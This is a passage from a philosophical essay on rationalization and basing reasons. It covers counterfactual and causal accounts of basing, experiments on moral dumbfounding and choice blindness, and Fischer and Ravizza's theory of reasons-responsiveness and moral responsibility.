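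So a verdict can rest on a reason without depending on it, or the reverse. One response is to drop the assumption that the counterfactuals must reveal a cause. The dissertation *Epistemic Reasons and the Basing Relation* (2001) does this for background beliefs, the many things a person believes without currently thinking about them. It explains basing among them by counterfactual dependencies, which may reflect only how we organise possibilities, and keeps a causal account for conclusions that people reach by deliberating. The counterfactual account seems more natural for the colleague's general conviction that patients decide who hears their diagnosis than for her answer to the nurse. But even for the conviction, it has to allow for people with two sufficient reasons, since losing either one would leave the conviction in place.

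### Swain's answer and the pendulum

The simple test is whether the person would reach the same verdict without the cited reason. Marshall Swain, in work published between 1979 and 1985, also tied reasons to causes but used a different counterfactual. He supposes that the verdict's actual causes were absent and the person reached the same verdict anyway, then asks whether the cited reason would have caused it. If it would have, and it was not already a cause, he calls it a pseudo-overdeterminant.

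On Swain's 1981 definition, a belief rests on a reason if the person has or once had that reason, and having it either causes the belief or would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent. Swain calls a reason of the second kind a pseudo-overdeterminant. Causes include reasons that overdetermine the belief, meaning that each would be enough on its own to produce it. Reasons for these reasons also count, and so on back through a long argument. Perceptions and sensations such as hunger count as reasons too. When we imagine the actual cause absent, we may make only the smallest changes needed to the person's situation. Otherwise almost any reason would qualify, because there is nearly always some remote circumstance in which it would have caused the belief.

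The definition corrects the simple test's mistake about overdetermination. A colleague who is moved by both the request and the rule bases her verdict on both, and one who never thought of the rule still bases her verdict on the request, because the request caused it. The definition also lets Swain agree with Lehrer about the superstitious lawyer. Without the cards, the lawyer could have believed in his client's innocence only if he had lost the desire that stopped the proof from convincing him.

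But the definition has an awkward result for the frightened colleague. Suppose she normally does what patients ask, and would have said no because of the request if she had not been so afraid. Then the request is a pseudo-overdeterminant, so by the definition her verdict rests on it and she is not rationalizing when she cites it, even though only the fear produced her verdict. The definition gives a different result for a colleague who has never cared what patients want, because the request would not have moved her even without the fear. This difference between the two women matters to anyone who will have to rely on them, but it concerns how they would have judged in other circumstances, and it seems wrong to use it to settle what produced this verdict.

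Tolliver objected with the case of a physics student who measures a pendulum's length and uses it to calculate the time of a swing. Suppose she had not measured the length but had somehow held both beliefs anyway. Tolliver argues that her belief about the time would then have caused her belief about the length, since she knows that each figure determines the other. Swain's definition therefore implies that her belief about the length rests on her belief about the time, although she actually reasoned from the length to the time.

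The same happens with the colleague who inferred the request from her certainty that the daughter must not be told. Suppose she was certain because of the rule. If the rule had not produced her verdict, but she had still held the verdict and believed the request had been made, the request would presumably have produced the verdict. Swain's definition therefore allows her verdict to rest on the request, even though she inferred the request from the verdict.

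Swain's defenders can reply that the student would have to make a new calculation, working out the length from the time, and that this is too large a change to her situation. If we forbid new inferences, the pendulum is no longer a counterexample. But the restriction does not help with the frightened colleague. She has already seen that the request supports her verdict, so we can imagine her without the fear and she would not need to infer anything new.

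### McCain's three conditions

Kevin McCain's 2012 definition uses an interventionist account of causation. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second in a regular way, once we set aside any redundant causes. A cause is direct if intervening on it would still make a difference when we set aside every other event that is causally relevant. On McCain's definition, a belief rests on a set of reasons if and only if three conditions hold at the time:

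1. Each reason in the set is a direct cause of the belief.
2. Each reason in the set is an actual cause of the belief.
3. If we switched off all the belief's other direct causes and left these reasons as they are, the person would still hold the belief.

Setting redundant causes aside solves the problem of overdetermination. To find out whether the request matters to a colleague who also respects the rule, we set the rule aside and then vary the request. Her verdict now changes with the request, and the request is enough to sustain it, so the verdict rests on the request. The second condition, that the reason is enough to sustain the verdict, excludes backup causes. A colleague who never thought of the rule does not base her verdict on it, and the frightened colleague does not base hers on the request.

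The third condition matters when motives are mixed. Suppose a colleague refuses a daughter in tears partly out of respect for the request and partly out of fear of a reprimand, and would give in without the fear. The request alone fails the third condition, so the colleague's verdict does not rest on it alone. If she cites only the request, she presents part of the explanation as the whole.

McCain's first condition deals with emotional cues by excluding indirect causes. The request affected the upset colleague's verdict only through her agitation, so it was not a direct cause. If a request triggered her "no" immediately, like a reflex, it would seem to be a direct cause, so the condition may not exclude every cue.

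Excluding indirect causes has a drawback, which McCain illustrates with an example about Sally. She believes p and that p implies q, so she infers q. She also believes that q implies t, so she infers t. Her belief in p is not a direct cause of her belief in t, so on McCain's definition the belief in t does not rest on p. Similarly, a colleague might infer from the patient's request that telling the daughter would betray his trust, and from this that she should keep quiet. Her verdict would then rest on her belief about betrayal and not on the request, even though she would naturally cite it.

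McCain answers that Sally's belief in t still depends on p, even though it is not based on p. Dependence of this kind has to be enough for genuine reasoning, or people would be rationalizing whenever they cited a fact two steps back from their conclusion. But if any indirect dependence were enough, we would again have to count the upset colleague as reasoning. We could require each step in the chain to be based on the one before. The colleague who reasoned about betrayal meets this requirement because each of her beliefs is based on the previous one, but the upset colleague does not, because agitation is not based on a request as its reason.

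McCain's definition classifies these cases better than Swain's, but it is harder to apply. The frightened colleague would have respected the request if she had not been afraid, while a sincere colleague respects the request but would have been afraid without it. Both say no if we remove only one of the two factors, and both say yes if we remove both. McCain's second condition distinguishes them because fear is the actual cause in the first case and the request is in the second, but we can't find that out by removing or adding the factors. We would need evidence about how the colleague reached her answer, such as whether she thought of the reprimand first.

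### Rebutting every reason a person gives

Psychologists have tried something like the simple test on people by arguing against their reasons. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) illustrates this with an invented case. Cassie turns down a can of tuna from her officemate Bernie because it has no dolphin-free label. Bernie explains that the can contains skipjack, which dolphins do not swim with. Cassie understands this and still refuses. If dolphins were her only concern and she trusts Bernie completely, her refusal no longer has a reason. But she may doubt his research, or have a rule against accepting presents from coworkers.

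Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Moral dumbfounding*. They interviewed 31 students at the University of Virginia. In one story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on vacation from college, decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In another, a woman who works in a pathology lab cooks and eats a piece of a donated body. The researchers wrote both stories so that nobody is harmed.

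The interviewer asked whether the act was wrong and why, then argued against each reason. If a participant mentioned inbreeding, the interviewer could point to the contraception. The interviewer told participants who said the siblings would suffer emotionally that no harm had been done. The share of participants who said what Julie and Mark did was OK rose from 20% at the start to 32% at the end, so about two thirds still condemned it. Haidt reported in 2001 that many eventually said something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". He and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding, "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons".

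Haidt and Björklund later described a second study, in a passage quoted in a moral psychology course's *lecture 03 handout*. Half the participants had to do an attention task during the interview. They were dumbfounded more often, but their judgments and their willingness to be persuaded did not change. This suggests that people need attention to find reasons, but not to reach and keep the verdict. Neither study appeared in a journal, and the doctoral thesis *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018) still described the 2000 study as the only direct evidence for dumbfounding.

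Haidt took the results as evidence that moral judgments come from quick intuitions and that people look for reasons afterwards. But an intuitive verdict can still rest on reasons, as the verdict of the nurse with thirty years' experience may. McHugh, McGann and colleagues point out in *Reasons or Rationalisations* that Haidt does not clearly separate the claim that reasoning causes judgments from the claim that reasons do. The interviews bear mostly on the first claim, and would bear on the second only if the interviewer had really taken away the participants' reasons.

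### Whether the participants had lost their reasons

Royzman and colleagues argue that the interviewer had not removed harm as a reason to condemn the siblings' act. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable they found parts of the story, from 0 to 100. The average was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer, and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or for people close to them. A person who expects harm has an ordinary reason to condemn the act, even if the interviewer insists that no one was harmed.

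In their second study, the researchers interviewed 28 students much as in the original experiment. Twenty-one condemned the act. Nineteen of these then heard a prepared statement that ended by saying it was a given that no harm had occurred or would occur. None changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons participants chose from a printed list fell from about two per person to less than one for every three people. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. By the usual signs they were dumbfounded, but at the end all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all 17 agreed that they should not have given up their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

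Ten participants said that incest was against moral norms or wrong in itself, reasons unrelated to harm that the interviewer's statement did not address. Seven of them still went on to say that they had no strong reason. The interview apparently changed what people were willing to say much more than what they believed.

The third study tried to count the people who really had no reasons. Fifty-three students completed three surveys over a semester. The first asked for their verdict on Julie and Mark. Four weeks later, the second asked whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if someone gets hurt, and whether they could believe that the siblings' act had done no harm. Only 14 accepted both that such acts are wrong only if they cause harm and that this one had caused none. Four of the 14 had condemned the act, and the researchers interviewed them. One changed her verdict, and another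 gave up the principle that harmless acts are acceptable. A third explained that he had only been reporting the usual norm, not condemning the act himself. The fourth admitted the inconsistency but kept both his verdict and his principle. Royzman and colleagues therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53.

This is strong evidence that the original interviews overstated how many people had no reasons, although the samples were small and consisted entirely of students. It is weaker evidence about what people's verdicts rested on. Disapproval was closely associated with the belief that the relationship would suffer, and once the researchers took this belief into account, disgust no longer predicted disapproval. We would expect this result if the verdict rested on the expected harm, but also if people first judged the act wrong and then inferred that it must do damage. Royzman and colleagues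 cite evidence that people do make this inference, and accept that many of their participants may have done so. They reply that these participants still sincerely believed in the harm and so still had a reason. This shows that the participants were not dumbfounded, but not that their verdicts rested on the harm, since they would have inferred the harm from the verdict, just as the student calculated the time from the length.

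### Endorsing, stating and applying a reason

McHugh and colleagues press this objection with an example. John suggests a swim to Pat, who declines because getting changed, dried and washed is too much effort. John adds that the beach will be crowded because of a surfing competition, and Pat says, "Yeah exactly!" Pat endorses the reason, but he had decided against swimming before he heard it.

McHugh and colleagues propose stricter conditions for attributing a verdict to a principle. People should be able to state the principle before anyone suggests it, and they should apply it consistently to other cases. In three online studies, with 110, 111 and 502 participants, McHugh and colleagues presented the story of Julie and Mark, asked for a verdict and an open-ended reason, and then showed counterarguments. Participants next chose between saying that there was nothing wrong, that it was wrong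 but they couldn't think of a reason, and that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason. The researchers counted participants as dumbfounded if they said it was wrong but couldn't think of a reason.

They also asked Royzman and colleagues' questions about harm and norms, to compare different rules for excluding people who had a reason. In the second and third studies, they tested consistency by asking about risky activities in general, boxing, and contact sports such as rugby. The table shows how many of the participants remaining under each rule were dumbfounded.

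| Participants excluded | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 110 | 21 of 111 | 88 of 502 |
| Those who endorsed the harm or norm principle | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 84 |
| Those who endorsed a principle and stated it themselves | 8 of 52 | 9 of 61 | 52 of 294 |
| As above, but for harm only if they also applied the principle consistently | not tested | 10 of 73 | 69 of 345 |

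The first study therefore also found almost no dumbfounding when it used Royzman and colleagues' rule. Under the stricter rules, between 14% and 20% of the remaining participants were dumbfounded. McHugh and colleagues also responded to the claim that social pressure explains dumbfounding. They noted that their own participants had no interviewer to please, and argued that Royzman and colleagues pressured their last four participants by pointing out inconsistencies and inviting them to revise their answers.

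McHugh and colleagues argue that endorsement is a poor guide because, in each study, more than half of the participants who saw nothing wrong with the act had endorsed a principle that was supposed to explain why people condemned it. This does show that a person can endorse such a principle without its determining her verdict. The stricter rule seems to do much better, since in the first study it excluded only 1 of the 22 participants who saw nothing wrong, while the older rule excluded 12. But people who see nothing wrong with an act are unlikely to volunteer a reason why it is wrong, so they would rarely meet the stricter conditions whether or not those conditions pick out the reasons that verdicts rest on.

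The consistency test is also demanding. Only one participant in the second study condemned all the risky activities, as the harm principle seemed to require. A person may think damage to a family matters in a way a boxer's bruises do not, because the boxer accepted the risk as part of a sport. McHugh and colleagues allow that narrower principles about particular kinds of harm might still be at work. So a participant could fail the test because she lacks a general principle, even though she bases her verdict on Julie and Mark entirely on the harm she expects them to suffer.

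People can also meet all three conditions and still be rationalizing. The frightened colleague can state the patient's request without prompting, endorse it as a reason, and apply the principle behind it to every other patient. The experienced nurse might state no reason, choose "wrong, but I can't think of a reason", and still have a verdict that rests on what she noticed about the patient. The stricter conditions make us less likely to credit people with reasons they merely agreed to when asked, but they do not show what sustains a verdict.

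### Defending a position one did not take

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, secretly changed people's verdicts instead of their reasons. In a park, they asked 160 volunteers to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. Others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be able to monitor e-mail and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

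The questionnaire was rigged to reverse some of its statements after the volunteers had rated them. Those statements were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When the volunteers turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed the opposite statements underneath. The ratings stayed where they were, so a person who had strongly agreed that such surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenters then asked the volunteers to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

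Volunteers corrected only about half of the reversals, even counting those they claimed afterwards to have noticed, and 69% accepted at least one. Those who noticed usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged transcripts of the explanations. Going by the judgments on which all three agreed, 53% of the volunteers had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. The researchers use the term "choice blindness" for this failure to notice a mismatch between one's choice and its apparent outcome.

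The volunteers did have opinions on these questions. The reversals they missed moved their ratings by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Volunteers with more extreme ratings noticed more often, but even at the very end of the scale almost a third of the reversals went unnoticed. Volunteers who described their moral opinions as strong noticed no more often than the rest. When the statements concerned current issues, politically active volunteers noticed more often than others.

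The volunteers' arguments for a reversed answer can hardly have been their reasons for the original one, since those arguments supported the opposite conclusion. The experiment thus shows that people can sincerely explain a moral judgment by reasons that had nothing to do with it, even within minutes of making it. The dumbfounding interviews could not establish this, but here we know what the verdict was before anyone asked for reasons.

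This does not show that people make up their reasons when nobody has altered the form. The volunteers may have remembered their actual reasons when they read their actual answers, and improvised only when an answer had been reversed and they had no reasons for it to remember. Those who accepted a reversal may also have changed their minds on the spot, so that the argument became their real reason for a new verdict. Hall and colleagues suggest that some of the reversed attitudes might have lasted if they had not told the volunteers about the trick.

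We can learn little from the wording of the explanations. The raters' estimates of each volunteer's position matched the rating on the form slightly more closely when the answer was reversed (a correlation of 0.71) than when it was genuine (0.59). Hall and colleagues say their result seems to support theories that people reach verdicts by intuition and construct the arguments afterwards. They also see a problem for those theories, because if the volunteers had strong moral gut feelings, the reversed statements should have felt wrong.

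### Removing a reason from a person

The dumbfounding interviews are harder to interpret than the simple test because an interviewer can tell a participant that no harm occurred but can't make her believe it. Royzman and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment in which Anderson, Lepper and Ross gave people cases suggesting either that risk-takers make good firefighters or that they make bad ones. The experimenters then told them that the evidence was worthless, and their opinions hardly changed. If a participant still expects Julie and Mark to suffer, she still has her reason, so the interview doesn't show whether her verdict would change without it.

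Changing the case would test a cited reason better than arguing would. Researchers could describe a patient who has asked for privacy to one group of nurses, and the same patient without the request to another. If fewer nurses in the second group said no, the request would have made a difference to some nurses. The comparison would not show which ones, or whether they took the request as a reason or were merely upset by it. If both groups gave the same answers, the hospital rule might explain why. Describing a ward without the rule would settle whether it did, although nurses might also have reasons of their own that the researchers had not thought to remove.

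To find out whether a particular nurse's verdict depends on the request, the researchers would have to give her both versions. She would probably remember the first when she read the second, and might repeat her answer to be consistent or change it because she had guessed what they were testing. Researchers can avoid this problem with a language model, which can answer each version without a record of the other.

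## Whether the reasoner responds to reasons in general: Fischer and Ravizza's account

Describing the same patient with and without his request would show whether the colleague's verdict depends on that request. The nurse could learn something more general by seeing how her colleague judges when other facts change. The patient might withdraw the request or become too confused to make one, or the daughter might need the diagnosis to protect her own health. A colleague whose answers change sensibly with such facts seems able to reason about confidentiality, however she reached her answer this time. In the 1990s the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed an influential theory of this ability to explain when people are morally responsible for what they do.

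### Responsibility without the ability to do otherwise

In 1969, Harry Frankfurt challenged the natural view that a person is responsible for an action only if she could have done something else. He used a kind of example now called a Frankfurt case. David Heering's *Explanationism about Freedom and Orthonomy* gives a recent one. Niklaas weighs the reasons for and against leaving his partner, and leaves because he loves someone else. He doesn't know that a rival has implanted a chip in his brain that would have made him leave if he had decided to stay. The chip is never triggered. Niklaas could not have stayed, yet most people would hold him responsible for leaving.

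The chip is a backup cause, so it defeats the simple counterfactual test. Niklaas would have left even if he had loved nobody else.

Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, uses a car to distinguish two kinds of control. A driver turns right, unaware that the steering is broken and the car would have gone right even if she had tried to turn left. She still steers the car to the right, so she has what Fischer calls guidance control, but she lacks regulative control, the power to make it go anywhere else. Fischer argues that responsibility requires only guidance control. He can therefore leave open whether anyone could ever have acted differently if the laws of nature determine everything that happens.

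Fischer explains guidance control by asking what the process that actually led to the action would have led to if the reasons had been different. He and Ravizza call this process the mechanism, which for Fischer means roughly "way". Niklaas's mechanism was ordinary practical reasoning. If his partner had been seriously ill, or his new love had been a passing fancy, he would presumably have reasoned his way to staying. We leave the chip out when we imagine these situations, because a decision produced by the chip would come from a different mechanism.

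Niklaas's decision alone does not reveal any of this, since the chip would have produced the same one. If the reasons changed, his own reasoning would sometimes lead him to stay, while the chip would make him leave however ill his partner was.

### How responsive a mechanism has to be

Fischer and Ravizza distinguish three grades of responsiveness. For each, we keep the kind of mechanism the same and imagine circumstances in which the person has sufficient reason to act differently. The mechanism is strongly responsive if she would always recognise that reason and act on it, and weakly responsive if she would do so in at least one such case. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (1998), they argue that the strong version demands too much and the weak version too little.

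Requiring strong responsiveness for moral responsibility would excuse everyone who acts from weakness of will. Suppose a colleague knows that she should keep quiet but tells the daughter anyway, just to end an awkward conversation. Her mechanism is not strongly responsive, because she recognised a sufficient reason to keep quiet and did not act on it, but we would still blame her.

Weak responsiveness would include people who respond only to bizarre reasons. McKenna imagines Edwina, who would refuse to help a man called Edward only if he were wearing a Yankees cap. Responding to more reasons would not necessarily put her more in touch with reality, for example if she would also refuse to help him when he had just been singing a Beatles song or smelled of garlic.

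Moderate responsiveness, the grade that Fischer and Ravizza adopt, treats recognising reasons and acting on them differently. They call the first capacity receptivity and the second reactivity. A mechanism is moderately responsive if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It is regularly receptive to reasons, some of them moral. There are possible scenarios in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and these scenarios form an understandable pattern.
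2. It is at least weakly reactive to reasons, which need not be moral. There is at least one possible scenario in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason.

Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain the conditions with a version of Fischer and Ravizza's ticket example. Someone buys a ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic for $50. To see whether his mechanism is receptive, we ask whether he would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy. Suppose he would, but he would not have seen $6 million as too high. Unless he could make sense of this, he does not seem to understand why a high price is a reason not to buy. Fischer and Ravizza imagine an interviewer who knows the person's values and beliefs and asks him about such cases. His answers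 must make sense to the interviewer, but they can contain mistakes.

Reactivity requires much less. The buyer's mechanism is reactive enough if there is one price at which he would recognise that he should not buy the ticket and would decline to buy it for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza justify this low standard by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to all of them. On this view, a buyer who knows he needs the $50 for rent but buys the ticket anyway could have acted on that reason, because he would have declined to buy it at $5 million.

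### The mechanism must be the person's own

Moderate responsiveness is not enough for responsibility, because someone could secretly install a responsive mechanism in another person through hypnosis or brain stimulation. Fischer therefore adds that the mechanism must be the person's own. A person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for acting from it, which requires her to have certain beliefs about her agency and its effects in the world. Professing these beliefs without holding them is not enough.

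In *Replies* (2000), Fischer and Ravizza answer a challenge from Alfred Mele about this condition. Mele's character Phil has come to believe that nobody is ever really responsible for anything, because everything we do has causes outside our control. He still cares about other people and acts accordingly. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that Phil is not responsible for what he does, because he does not see his behavior as an exercise of freedom. They compare him to a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken. They concede that this is among the most contentious parts of their view, and Fischer later said that he could do without it if necessary.

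In this form, the condition seems unnecessary for recognising rationalization. Phil's theory about freedom gives us no reason to doubt that he keeps a patient's secret because the patient asked him to. An outside source of a mechanism might still matter in some other way, and that separate question arises for anyone whose dispositions came from manipulation or design.

### Fred, Marcia and one burning house

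Mele also objected that weak reactivity is too easy to satisfy. His character Fred has such severe agoraphobia that he has not left his house in ten years, even for his daughter's wedding. But he is more afraid of raging fires, and if his house had been on fire that day, he would have gone out and then attended the wedding. His mechanism therefore counts as weakly reactive, because there is a scenario in which he recognises a sufficient reason to leave and leaves for that reason. Mele doubts that Fred is responsible for staying at home, since he did not bring the phobia on himself and it takes something as terrifying as a fire to move him.

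Fischer and Ravizza reply that Fred is responsible, but that this does not make him blameworthy. They want to distinguish him from people whose urges are truly irresistible and from people whose brains someone else controls. They also suggest that the drastic incentive Fred needs may help explain why we should not blame him. In a footnote they add that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any, so Fred's could have responded even to the reason he actually had, his daughter's wedding.

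The reply depends on that footnote. Fred's flight from the fire shows that a greater fear can overcome his fear of going out, but it is hard to see how this shows that he could have gone out for his daughter's sake.

McKenna suggests requiring more than one scenario in which the person reacts, though not as broad a pattern as for receptivity. He concedes that it is hard to say how many scenarios are enough, and one suggestion in his notes is to make the requirement strong enough to deal with the counterexamples. Fischer has said that he could give up the claim that reactivity is all of a piece and keep his main conclusions.

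*Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) keeps a minimum standard but adds degrees above it. Marcia promises to pick a friend up at the airport and doesn't, because she is depressed and can't get off the couch. Thomas breaks the same promise because one of his favorite movies is on television. Both would have left home for a million dollars or to escape a fire, so both meet the condition of weak reactivity. But the paper measures reactivity by how different the world would have to be before the person acted on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. Thomas would presumably have gone to the airport if the movie had been slightly duller, while Marcia would have needed something much more dramatic, so she is less responsible than he is. Receptivity also comes in degrees on this account, depending on how intelligible the pattern of reasons a person recognises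 is, which helps explain why we blame young adolescents less than adults.

Another way to tighten the standard is to require that the mechanism actually respond to reasons often enough over a period of time. Fred fails this test, because his family tried many times in ten years to persuade him to leave the house, and he never did. An observer can also apply the test, at least in principle, without guessing what would happen in a fire that never broke out. But the test covers only the reasons that happened to come up. On a ward where the hospital rule always agrees with what patients want, a colleague who cares only about the rule can have a perfect record for years.

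### Blind spots

Todd and Tognazzini raise a problem about receptivity. Their character Tony slaps you in the face to amuse his friends. He can see that causing pain to Jessica, Brian or anyone else is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he can't see this about your pain. He would have refrained from slapping Jessica because it would hurt her, so his mechanism is reactive. He also recognises reasons across a wide range of cases. He therefore seems moderately responsive, although he could not have recognised the reason not to slap you.

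Fischer and Ravizza could reply that a pattern with such an odd gap is not understandable. But then Tony's mechanism would not be receptive when he slaps Jessica either, so he would not be responsible for the slap, although he knows that her pain matters.

Todd and Tognazzini consider a principle on which anyone who can recognise one reason of a certain type, such as a reason about pain, can recognise all reasons of that type. This would make Tony impossible, but it would not rule out someone who recognises every type of reason except those about pain and faces a choice in which only pain matters. They prefer to add the condition that the person can recognise the actual reason. This means there must be a possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, the same reason is present, and the person recognises it.

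The added condition is useful for moral verdicts because people's lapses are often limited to particular kinds of cases. A colleague might respect the privacy of every patient except those with addictions. If the nurse checked her judgment on twenty other patients, the result would be reassuring but would not apply to the patient in question. Heering (2022), in *Reasons-responsiveness, modality and rational blind spots*, uses such gaps to argue against treating responsiveness as a general property that depends on how people act in a suitable proportion of possible situations.

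Ramirez (2015), in *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath*, attacks the idea of a single general capacity more directly. He argues that psychopathy suggests at least two systems underlie our receptivity to reasons, and at least two underlie our reactivity. If so, reactivity is not a single capacity, and a psychopath who acts sensibly on one kind of reason may be unable to act on another. He adds that Fischer and Ravizza's replies to such worries assume internalism, roughly the view that a person's reasons depend on what can motivate her. This is awkward for them because they want their theory to be neutral about the nature of reasons.

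Even if we set psychopaths aside, the definition is lenient about moral reasons, because it requires people to recognise some of them but not to act on any. The frightened colleague knows that patients' wishes count and could explain to an interviewer when they do, and the prospect of a reprimand changes what she does. She may therefore be moderately responsive to reasons even if no patient's wish has ever influenced her actions.

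### Which mechanism is it?

These tests keep the mechanism fixed, so they depend on what counts as the same mechanism. Fischer relies on intuition to decide this, and assumes only that we have intuitions about the clear cases. Niklaas's reasoning and the chip are clearly different mechanisms. McKenna has sketched a standard based on how morally competent people interpret their own and others' actions, and Ramirez asks what would unite several systems of receptivity and reactivity into one mechanism.

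One of the harder cases on the ward is the colleague who says no because of the patient's request for privacy, but who would have remembered the hospital rule without it. If her mechanism is thinking about what to tell relatives, it includes remembering the rule, and she would have said no even without the request. If her mechanism is considering what the patient wants, remembering the rule belongs to a different mechanism, and without the request she would have said yes. We could describe the mechanism more narrowly, as saying no because the patient asked for privacy, but that mechanism could never lead to a yes, so it would not be responsive in anybody.

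For the frightened colleague, the result depends on which mechanism we choose. Her general way of thinking about relatives responds to many reasons. Her fear of a reprimand responds to changes in the rules and in the management, but not to what patients want. If we choose the fear, the test gives the result we expect for someone who is rationalizing. But we can choose it only if we already know that fear produced her verdict, which is what the nurse was trying to find out.

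Coates and Swenson also have to make this kind of choice, and they treat Marcia's mechanism as her depressed practical reasoning, not as practical reasoning in general. This seems right, but we can say so only because her story includes her depression.

### From actions to verdicts

Fischer and Ravizza's theory concerns actions, and a verdict is closer to a belief. People can't usually adopt a belief at will. If someone offered you a fortune to believe that it rained on Aristotle's thirtieth birthday, you couldn't do it, even if you wanted to. Conor McHugh (not the McHugh of the dumbfounding studies) argues in *Attitudinal Control* that we can still be responsible for our beliefs. Intentions aren't under voluntary control either, and we are responsible for those. We control both by revising them directly in response to reasons.

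McHugh therefore applies the theory to beliefs. He proposes that a person is responsible for a belief only if she formed it or sustains it by a mechanism that is her own and that is receptive and reactive to epistemic reasons, such as evidence. If the evidence changed, she would, in an appropriate range of cases, recognise this and revise her belief. He describes two ways a mechanism can fail to respond to reasons. People with paranoid delusions keep their beliefs against any evidence, often by reinterpreting it as support, so they lack receptivity. People with repressed beliefs, or with prejudices they sincerely disavow, may recognise that the evidence is against the belief and still be unable to lose it, so they lack reactivity.

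The same scheme fits moral verdicts if we restrict it to considerations that bear on whether the act is right. A million dollars might have got Marcia to the airport, but it would not have been a reason to think it was all right to leave her friend there. This restriction removes some of the strange incentives that made weak reactivity so easy to satisfy, but extreme moral reasons remain. Suppose a colleague would agree to tell the daughter only if the daughter would otherwise die. The colleague reacts to a moral reason in at least one scenario, yet ordinary reasons seem to have no more effect on her verdicts than the wedding had on Fred. McHugh's requirement of an appropriate range fits her case better than weak reactivity does.

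Receptivity and reactivity are also harder to separate for verdicts than for actions. Marcia knew she ought to go and stayed on the couch, which is a familiar kind of failure. It is less clear what it would mean for someone to see that the reasons show telling is right and still judge it wrong. The more common failure is probably that a person agrees that each new consideration matters but finds each time that it does not matter enough to change her verdict.

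McHugh also connects responsiveness to basing. When someone reasons to a conclusion, she bases it on her premises. Beliefs that arise automatically can also rest on reasons, but only if the person is disposed to do the corresponding reasoning, for example when challenged. So the nurse with thirty years' experience would base her immediate "no" on the patient's manner only if she were disposed to reason from it. This is stricter than the view in *Epistemic Reasons II*, which allows a belief to rest on how something looks without any inference. The frightened colleague meets this condition as easily as she met Moser's.

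### Rationalizing with a responsive mechanism

A person can meet all these conditions and still rationalize. McHugh points out that the believer need not be responding to any genuine reason in the actual case, because the condition concerns what she would do across a range of cases. She can therefore be responsible for a belief she formed by wishful thinking, as long as in some scenarios she would not have believed what she wished were true.

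Marie van Loon (2018), in *Responsibility for Self-Deception*, goes further and argues that people who deceive themselves always meet McHugh's condition. Her example is Annie, who wishes that she were still in love with Alvy. Annie takes the knots in her stomach when he is near as a sign of love, although they come from growing anxiety, and ignores that she avoids touching him. Van Loon follows Mele in treating self-deception as a false belief that goes against the overall weight of the evidence and results from handling that evidence in a biased way. She argues that Annie must be able to recognise what the evidence against her wish supports (receptivity) and react to it (reactivity) in order to neutralise it.

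If this is right, skill at rationalizing is itself a form of responsiveness. But "always" seems too strong. Paranoid people also explain contrary evidence away, and McHugh counts them as lacking receptivity. Annie must differ from them in that some evidence would make her give up her belief, such as feeling only relief after Alvy moved out. Van Loon's argument shows that Annie can tell which evidence is unwelcome, but not that she would ever let it change her mind.

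Many rationalizers are responsive to reasons in this fuller sense. Dana, who kept the newspaper seller's $20, would have seen at once that it was wrong for anyone else to keep it. The frightened colleague might follow patients' wishes on any ward where nobody threatened her with a reprimand. A good record in other cases is some evidence that a person judged this one on its merits, but the evidence is weaker when she has a motive that was absent from those cases.

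Schwitzgebel's revolutionary has the opposite profile. He is not rationalizing by the definition used here, but his verdicts on anything involving the revolution respond to almost no reasons, which is what seemed wrong with his thinking. The predetermination account comes close to defining rationalization as the failure of a narrowly described mechanism to respond to reasons.

An unresponsive reasoner can also judge for a good reason on a particular occasion. A colleague who usually ignores patients may be struck by this patient's plea and say no because of it. Responsiveness is a capacity, so someone who has it may not use it, and someone whose capacity is poor may sometimes use it well.

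### Why the reasoner gave this verdict

Heering argues that to act freely for a good reason, a person must exercise the capacity to respond to reasons, not only have it. Someone who has the capacity may still act in line with good reasons by accident. To show that the actual explanation of an action matters, he gives the example of Niklaas, who tells his partner that he is leaving because a villain has threatened to kill him if he stays. If the threat played no part in his decision, his partner can answer, "That's not why you are breaking up with me!" even if the threat is real.

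Some philosophers try to explain the connection between reason and action by how closely the two match across possible situations. Heering's counterexample is Roland, who is very bad at seeing what he has reason to do. He wears a device that tells him what his friend Daniele would do in his place, and he follows it because he knows that Daniele is very good at responding to reasons. Daniele would leave his own partner because he loves someone else, so Roland leaves his. Roland's actions follow the reasons as closely as Daniele's do, but he is only imitating Daniele.

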